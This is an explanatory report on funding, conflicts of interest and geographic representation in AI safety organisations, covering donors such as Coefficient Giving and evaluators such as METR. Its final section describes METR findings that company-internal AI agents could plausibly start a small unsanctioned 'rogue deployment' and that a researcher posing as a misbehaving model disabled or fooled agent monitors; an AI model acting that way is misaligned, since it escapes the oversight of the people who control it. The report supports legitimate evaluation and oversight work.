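# Independence and global representation in AI safety research organisations

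## What independence and representation mean for an AI safety organisation

AI safety organisations study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, or campaign to influence companies and governments. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time staff according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Most of these organisations depend on a few donors, on governments, or on the cooperation of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. An organisation is independent if it can reach and publish findings that its backers dislike. Representation concerns whether people from a few rich countries hold most of the posts and votes.

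American states have begun to write independence requirements into law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the new statutes. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, an organisation can earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, though no developer has to hire one. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits from 2028. Many of the bills include a statement that no standard yet exists for judging the evaluators.

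### Who does the work and who pays

*Map of AI Safety v2* announced a directory that sorts the field into 16 categories, including podcasts and newsletters. Five kinds of organisation do most of the research, testing and campaigning.

Research nonprofits, such as Redwood Research in California, look for ways to keep AI systems under control or to understand how they work internally. Charitable donors usually fund these nonprofits, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor.

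Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. They are funded by donors, governments, or the companies whose models they test. Some are embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems and people.

Advocacy groups try to change policy or public opinion. PauseAI organises protests for a halt to AI development, while the Future of Life Institute lobbies and makes grants. Donors and members usually pay for this work, and AI companies sometimes contribute.

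AI safety institutes are taxpayer-funded government bodies that research and test the safety or security of advanced AI. Their official names vary, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Ten members founded an international network of institutes in 2024: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a think tank on European policy, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China later founded their own institutes.

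International panels, such as the United Nations scientific panel on AI, read and summarise the evidence for governments and do not usually test models themselves. Governments tend to pay for these panels, directly or through an international body, and often have a say in who sits on them.

### Four channels through which independence can leak away

Independence here means the freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without control or pressure from those who stand to gain or lose from the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical conditions for evaluators. They must be able to run and repeat their tests, and they must have the institutional continuity to keep working over time. For example, an evaluator may be free to publish whatever it likes but still rely on computing power that a provider can switch off.

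Money is the most familiar channel of influence. Suppose a small testing firm earns most of its income from one AI developer. Its draft report describes the developer's safeguards as "weak", but the contract is up for renewal that month, so the firm changes the word to "improving" without being asked. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this risk with the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They propose a common fund into which companies might pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund, rather than any individual company, would choose and pay the assessors. Donors have filled part of the gap so far, but a group that depends on donors who fear catastrophe has some reason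 to find evidence of one.

An organisation can refuse all company money and still depend on companies for access to models. For example, a developer might let a university laboratory test each new model a month before release, then allow only four days for the next model after the laboratory publishes a harsh paper. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators already complain of restricted information and very short deadlines. The company sets the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much say over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. Adan and colleagues draw on the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even where nobody censors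 them.

The third channel is the movement of staff. For example, an evaluator's best tester might have left an AI company last year, still hold shares that she cannot sell until next year, and now have to grade that company's newest model. A tester may also hope for a job at the company under test. Few people have the right skills, and many of them have worked at AI companies, so an evaluator that hired none of these companies' former employees would struggle to find staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and public registers of conflicts of interest.

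Whoever appoints an organisation's leaders can influence its work without altering any findings. For example, a donor might supply most of an institute's budget and hold two of its five board seats. When the director retires, the board might shortlist only candidates who have never criticised the donor's other investments. In a government institute, a minister who can replace the director has similar influence. Overlaps between funding and leadership are common in AI safety. A contractor who mapped the field in spring 2026 for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found the same long-standing funder in senior positions at four organisations. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), several funders hold leadership or advisory roles in groups they have funded, and the contractor saw nothing improper in it.

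In the extreme case, each of the four channels leads to capture, where a body meant to check an interest comes to serve that interest, intentionally or not.

### Bias and the appearance of bias

A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment, family or ambition that could bias a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. A tester who still owns shares in a model's developer may grade the model fairly, while a colleague with no shares may distort a finding out of friendship or a wish to have discovered something alarming. Outsiders can see the shares but not the reasoning behind the grade, so they will discount the tester's result. A visible conflict therefore makes an evaluator's findings weaker evidence, even when they are correct.

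Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers allow for possible bias but does not reduce any actual bias. Recusal, which removes a person with a conflict from the work or decision it affects, addresses both the bias and readers' doubts, but the work loses that person's expertise. Because many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise under which a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit, while other team members may hold it if they disclose it. Whether that is strict enough depends on how much financial ties bias results, and there is little evidence on this from AI but a great deal from medicine.

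### What medicine learned about sponsored research

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and most trial reports declare who paid, so researchers can compare results by funder. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs or medical devices, found through searches that ran into 2015. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

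Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often than other studies did, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The result for harms was very uncertain, with a ratio of 1.37 from only four papers and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

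The company-funded studies matched the others on most standard checks of method and did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who receives which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship carries a bias that the standard tools for assessing a study's quality do not catch. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports the same pattern for food, where differences in quality did not explain why industry studies reached such different conclusions. This is a problem for industry-affiliated authors who want readers to judge a paper on its methods alone.

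At least part of the gap could be innocent, because companies may simply fund drugs that work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Effexor's manufacturer alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Companies did tend to test better drugs and pick weaker comparison drugs, but neither habit can explain a gap between trials of identical pairings.

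Most of that gap arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. It was also smaller after medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance, which lets others see when a result is missing.

These numbers do not carry over to AI, because medicine has thousands of fairly uniform trials, while AI evaluations are few, differ widely in method, and concern models that change every few months. The direction of the bias is also less clear. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe, but a single test can show that an AI model is highly capable, which its developer may like, and that the same capability is dangerous, which the developer may dislike. The Cochrane review compares industry funding with all other funding, and Oostrom leaves academic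 and governmental motives aside because financial ones are easier to assign to a particular drug. Neither shows what happens when the funder is a philanthropist with strong views about AI risk, which is the common case among AI safety nonprofits.

For AI safety organisations, the way drug trial evidence was distorted is a better guide than the numbers. If most of the distortion came from which results were published, then the first thing to ask about an AI evaluator is who can delay, edit or stop publication, and the second is how good its methods are. Outsiders also have fewer ways to catch a suppressed result in AI. Other researchers can run a new trial of a drug already on sale, as they did with Effexor, but nobody can test an AI model before its release without the developer's consent.

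### Three measures of representation

Representation is about who holds seats, jobs and votes in a body, as distinct from influence, which is whether those people change what the body does. Claims about how "global" an organisation is usually rest on one of three measures, and the answer depends heavily on which one is used.

Representation can be measured by people's nationality (citizenship or origin), where they live and work, and their decision-making power. A Kenyan researcher at a London institute adds a nationality to its staff list but no capacity in Nairobi, and may know Kenya's current problems less well than a foreigner who works there. Decision-making power is the hardest of the three to measure. It covers who sets the agenda, controls the budget, has a vote and signs off the findings.

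A 2025 international exercise to test AI agents shows the difference between taking part and holding power. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Measures based on nationality or place of work would both count this as African participation. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and found that African teams that designed their own tests, but relied on others for computing power or model access, never got beyond partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Still, a group from the Global South (broadly Africa, Latin America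 and developing Asia) can be represented and have full academic freedom but be unable to check a claim for itself.

### How large the field is, and where

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 67 active technical organisations, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and 49 non-technical ones working on policy, governance or advocacy, with the equivalent of 500. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400 people in total. The inclusion rule is loose, since an organisation only had to focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. Within companies, the analysis aims to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The staff figures are what the analysis calls an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

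Readers soon found errors and gaps in the list. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. A third pointed out that the author always revised past years' figures upwards, and thought the true current figure might be 50% higher or even double. The author attributed the revisions partly to wider coverage and partly to a simpler model of how organisations grow. Other readers pointed out that the list omitted policy groups such as Pour Demain and Good Ancestors, university researchers who do safety work without using the label, and many Chinese groups, which is the most serious omission for any question of geography.

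The count does not record countries, but sorting the originally published list by hand gives a rough breakdown. Five recognisably Chinese entries have about 45 staff between them, or 4% of the total, and no entry is recognisably African, Indian or Latin American. Of the ten founding members of the government network, only the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU have entries for their institutes. The list therefore reflects whom an English-speaking researcher can find online as much as where the work happens.

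MATS's 2026 mapping was meant to identify every organisation, along with its headcount and spending, and the contractor expected a formal report later in the year. Double-counting was a constant problem because the same people appear on several staff lists and some organisations devote only part of their effort to AI.

Publication data give a more reliable picture of geography, but they cover a much wider field. The *Research Almanac* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language papers by the country of the authors' organisations. The figures below are from ETO's *AI safety* and cover 2019 to 2024.

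| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of highly cited articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 39.8 |

India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, but its share of highly cited papers is half its share of all papers. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten on either measure. China's 12% share is three times its share of the staff list, even though the data exclude papers published only in Chinese.

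These figures measure place of work, although ETO's notes to the table use the term author "nationality". They are also imprecise. As ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains, a machine-learning model selects the papers using a deliberately broad definition of AI safety, and it makes mistakes. That earlier release gave American organisations 30% of the papers for 2018 to 2023. The two periods share five years, so the drop to 21% is probably due at least partly to changes in the data. Some papers have no information about where their authors work, which lowers every country's share. The United States and China hold the same ranks in both releases, but a gap of one or two percentage points between smaller countries means little.

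## Coefficient Giving and the donors who fund AI safety research

Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors on where to give, and it channels more money to AI safety than any other philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy and became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has given $7 billion so far, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

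Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI, global health and farm animal welfare. Its founders and many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Alexander Berger, its chief executive since 2023, told Smith that the organisation took up AI about ten years ago because even a small chance of such a large outcome justified the attention.

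### How much Coefficient gives, and its share of the total

Coefficient's AI safety budget was fairly small until recently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, using Open Philanthropy's public grants database, puts it at about $46 million in 2023. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for funders and grant seekers, counts about $400 million in 226 published grants. In May 2026 a Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants that year. These sources may define AI safety differently, and Open Philanthropy often made large multi-year grants, which distort single-year figures. Even so, the budget seems to have grown about twentyfold in three years.

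Coefficient's share of the field's funding depends on what counts as the field. The table uses the bulletin's figures for nine funders, and each percentage is that funder's share of the column total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 74% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
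| Macroscopic | $30M | 6% | $100M | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | $16M | 3% | $50M | 3% |

These percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the 2026 figure for Longview, which advises major donors, is double its growth over six months. The table also leaves out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies, and including them would change the percentages considerably. With the *Overview*'s 2023 estimates for company teams, universities and smaller donors added to the total, Open Philanthropy's share for that year is about a third.

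*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives a similar share of 30 to 40%. It also reports that Coefficient has given $336 million to AI safety research since 2017. The *Overview* gives the same number as the total of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had then given to all causes. The article is the origin of a claim that the whole $336 million went to the evaluators of AI companies, but the total also includes grants for university centres, training programmes and careers, so only part of it can have reached anyone who tests models. Elsewhere, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes the $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011, which is too low by a factor of about twenty. The number is also out of date, since Coefficient gave more than that to AI safety in 2025 alone.

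Individual organisations can depend on one donor far more heavily than the field does. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and ran down its savings. The tax filing gives no reason for the fall, which could mark the end of a multi-year grant. In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million. The following July, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this capacity clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Both points are plausible, and they mean that one funder changing its mind could remove much of the outside expertise available after an incident.

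In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that this is a problem. It asks other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. By its own account, Coefficient was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and a smaller fund had already begun to pay for such work. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts. It also advises more than 20 individual donors on their own giving.

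Relying on a single American funder also limits who can take part. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from December 2024, estimates that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States went without full Good Ventures funding because they did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient Giving similarly says that European policy groups benefit from having identifiably European donors. The people who choose the grants may also have similar backgrounds. When the grantmaker's post listed four colleagues Coefficient had hired early in their careers, a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

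### The OpenAI grant and the ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant went to a developer. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three annual payments of $10 million. Open Philanthropy took no equity, but under the agreement Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership instead. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership itself, because a funder close to a leading laboratory could encourage alignment research there and learn how the field was developing.

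The same page says that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy says it usually avoided paying too much of any group's budget because the group might become accountable mainly to its donor. The donor would then have to choose between giving the group distorting advice and leaving it with almost no oversight. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had enough other income to avoid this, but said that was less true of its other AI grantees.

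Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky is married to Daniela, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). So a founder of the field's largest funder now helps write the safety rules of a company that the funder's grantees assess.

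Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved $500 million of that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source. Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on the board of GiveWell. Daniela Amodei was also on GiveWell's board as of February 2025, and GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* explains which decisions she stays out of.

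*Who Funds the Watchdogs* finds no evidence that Karnofsky's job influenced Coefficient's grants, but it goes too far in arguing that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with the work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then require recusal, a second reviewer, or disclosure to the people who approve the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, and a board seat was the central feature of the OpenAI grant. However, the published summary covers team members and has no rule on the investments of the donors whose money they give away.

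### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a more direct conflict of interest and has dealt with it differently. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. He also invested in DeepMind. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care" and steer the companies towards safety. By then he thought the plan had failed, because people who worried in private avoided acting on their concerns in public.

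Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and made 89 grants in 2025. Outside evaluators called recommenders assess the applicants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve recommenders in three tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom. Nine agreed to have their names published. The recommenders enter their valuations of each applicant into a simulation that allocates the money, discuss the results, and revise their entries until the last meeting.

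This arrangement lets someone with no shares in Anthropic argue for a grant to one of its critics, without Tallinn having to judge the critic's case. Outsiders can also see who most of the recommenders are. But the separation is only partial, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that funders decide how far to defer to each recommender, and in one round of about $21 million they could also adjust the final amounts. A donor can therefore favour the recommenders he agrees with.

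The process also does not change where the money comes from. SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies on their safety practices, has Tallinn as its main funder and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades are evidence against the idea that Tallinn's funding makes SaferAI lenient. But readers cannot tell whether a group without these ties would also have ranked Anthropic first, and a panel of recommenders does not solve that problem.

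### Donations from AI company staff

Until 2026 most of the wealth of Anthropic's staff was in unsold company equity. In February the company closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion, and soon afterwards let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at that valuation. By comparison, the nine funders in the table gave about $0.5 billion to AI safety in 2025.

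Much of this money will go elsewhere, including to global health charities and political campaigns, and some may never be donated. Such staff pledges are usually not legally binding, and David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy. But the likely donors know the AI safety field well. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

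Share listings would turn far more of this wealth into cash. In September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both still planning to list, Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The projection depends on both companies listing at close to their expected values and on donors spending 10% of the assets each year. If donors spent 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, they would give about $18 billion a year. The $40 billion projection also covers all causes, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient.

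### How a share price could reach an evaluator's budget

An evaluator's income could depend on the company it assesses without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose employees of an AI company put $600 million of their shares into a charitable fund, which gives away 10% of its assets each year, or $60 million. A tenth of that, $6 million, goes to an evaluator with a budget of $10 million. The evaluator tests the company's new model and reports a serious flaw, customers leave, and the shares lose 30% of their value. The fund now has $420 million and gives away $42 million. If it keeps the same proportions, the evaluator's grant drops to $4.2 million and its budget shrinks by 18%.

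The size of the cut depends on how much of the evaluator's budget comes from the fund, how much of the fund is still in the company's shares, and how far the share price falls. In this example, multiplying 60% by 100% by 30% gives 18%. If the fund had sold half its shares at the start and held the cash, the cut would be 9%. If the evaluator had relied on the fund for only a fifth of its budget, the cut would be 6%. Grants of a fixed amount over several years would delay the loss, and reserves would soften it.

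One evaluator's report will rarely move a share price that much. A general fall in AI shares is a more realistic danger, because it would hit many evaluators at once, whatever they had published. Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year, according to the *Overview*, and recipients had to return many of the later donations in the bankruptcy. Anthropic has real revenue, so a fall in its share price should not force charities to repay past gifts, but it could still end future ones.

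Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding will rise and fall with them. This is an exaggeration for 2026, because Good Ventures, whose wealth came mainly from Facebook, is still expected to provide more than half of the money in the table. The claim would become more accurate if the new donors gave roughly as much as they have pledged and kept most of their wealth in shares.

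### Companies and their foundations as donors

The OpenAI Foundation already depends on the value of one company. It is a nonprofit with a 26% stake in OpenAI's business, and most of its roughly $130 billion is equity that it cannot hand out as grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation gave an early round of $40.5 million to nonprofits in civic engagement and workforce development. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called that "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources.

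The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025, which would make it the third-largest funder in the table. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible for this work, which covers AI model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). A research group that applied for money to test OpenAI's models would therefore be asking people with duties to OpenAI to fund findings that could hurt the company. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by letting outsiders choose such grants, as Tallinn does, though its income would still depend on OpenAI's success.

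Companies also give directly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund for AI safety research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants of its own. In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million to support workers displaced by AI, starting with research into the effects of AI adoption. One critic told Fortune (2026) that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to companies. Even a scrupulous researcher who takes company money works on questions the company chose to fund.

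### Is the field captured?

Williams (November 2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. An essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, had made a more detailed case that March. As *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises it, effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, where they become rich and then give money, through the movement's own advisers, to groups that evaluate those companies. In this account, groups whose work is compatible with the companies' plans receive money and groups that want to constrain the industry are at a disadvantage, even if no one plans this or gives instructions.

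Some evidence fits the argument. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit can formally meet that condition even if its main donors own Anthropic shares. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, publicly said Coefficient had refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic’s interests". Coefficient, the largest donor, is also helping to decide which evaluators exist, because it has begun to create organisations itself. It identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps to start the project, and its post lists a scorecard for AI companies and more third-party auditors among the projects it wants.

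Elmore's complaint is hard to assess, since a funder might turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would compare groups that criticise Anthropic with equally radical groups that concentrate on its rivals. If Anthropic's critics raised less money from the same donors, Anthropic's influence would be the likely reason.

Defenders of the funders can point to grants that a captured donor would be unlikely to make. Open Philanthropy funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Transformer lists with PauseAI among the groups unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic's shares. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and a long discussion of the donors' conflicts of interest. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws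 and off-switches, any of which could cost the companies he has invested in a great deal of money. These examples show that the donors do not fund only their friends. They are weaker evidence of how a much larger sum from company staff would be spent, because most of that money has yet to arrive.

A second defence is that donors are becoming more varied. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that, of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. Coefficient's share of the funding in the table is also expected to fall from 74% to 56%. But more donors do not add much independence if their wealth depends on the same few companies. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for a good part of the expected change, and an evaluator that replaced some of its Good Ventures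 money with grants from the foundation would have more funders but a closer tie to a company it tests.

The funders' supporters can also say that the funders do not edit their grantees' reports, and there is no public evidence that Coefficient has changed a grantee's findings. This is less reassuring than it would be in drug research, where much of the distortion came from unpublished results. A philanthropist's influence mostly comes earlier, when choosing which groups and questions to fund. The evidence supports the claim that the field depends on a small circle of donors with ties to the companies under study, but it does not show that the field has come to serve those companies.

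### Refusing some kinds of money

Some grantees limit whose money they accept. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, takes no donations from for-profit organisations and rejects any gift that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. Its published rules, which date from when another charity, Effective Ventures, was its legal sponsor, also ask staff with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to recuse themselves from decisions, and those with a strong conflict to offer no opinion. The conflict rules mattered in practice because the chair of GovAI's advisory board, its founder Allan Dafoe, worked at DeepMind.

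GovAI's ban on for-profit donors stops companies from funding it directly, but most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, and the ban does not cover a gift from an Anthropic employee who has just sold shares. GovAI would have to decide whether its more general rule covered such a gift. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer asked in March 2026, while METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts neither corporate gifts from frontier AI developers nor personal donations from their employees. A group with a rule that strict may forgo a lot of funding if much of the field's new money comes from those employees.

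## METR, an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but takes no payment from them and no longer accepts gifts from their employees. Its record therefore gives some idea of how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing company money.

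### Origins and work

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research nonprofit that Paul Christiano started after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the team. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, then became a separate nonprofit called METR in December. METR is based in Berkeley, California, and is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual legal form for an American charity. It has no shareholders, and a board of directors is responsible for it.

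METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Any well-funded group could do studies like these using models on sale, without a company's permission.

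Assessing the companies themselves does require permission. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusions were that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a serious attempt to shut it down.

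As part of the same project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded, from evidence available only inside the company, that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

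### Donors and the rule on employee gifts

METR says it is funded by donations. Its first large grant came in 2024 through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Sijbrandij Foundation. It also receives money from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden, as well as donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. The donor list gives no amounts, so it does not show whether METR relies heavily on any one donor.

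METR also receives public money. Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, pays METR for technical advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income. Its funding is more international than its work with companies, since all five developers it names as partners are American or American-owned.

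In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The change probably happened in 2026. In March of that year, Transformer reported that METR refused money from AI companies and their executives, which fits the older rule. The stricter wording appears on a donation page that also mentions the Frontier Risk Report, which came out in May.

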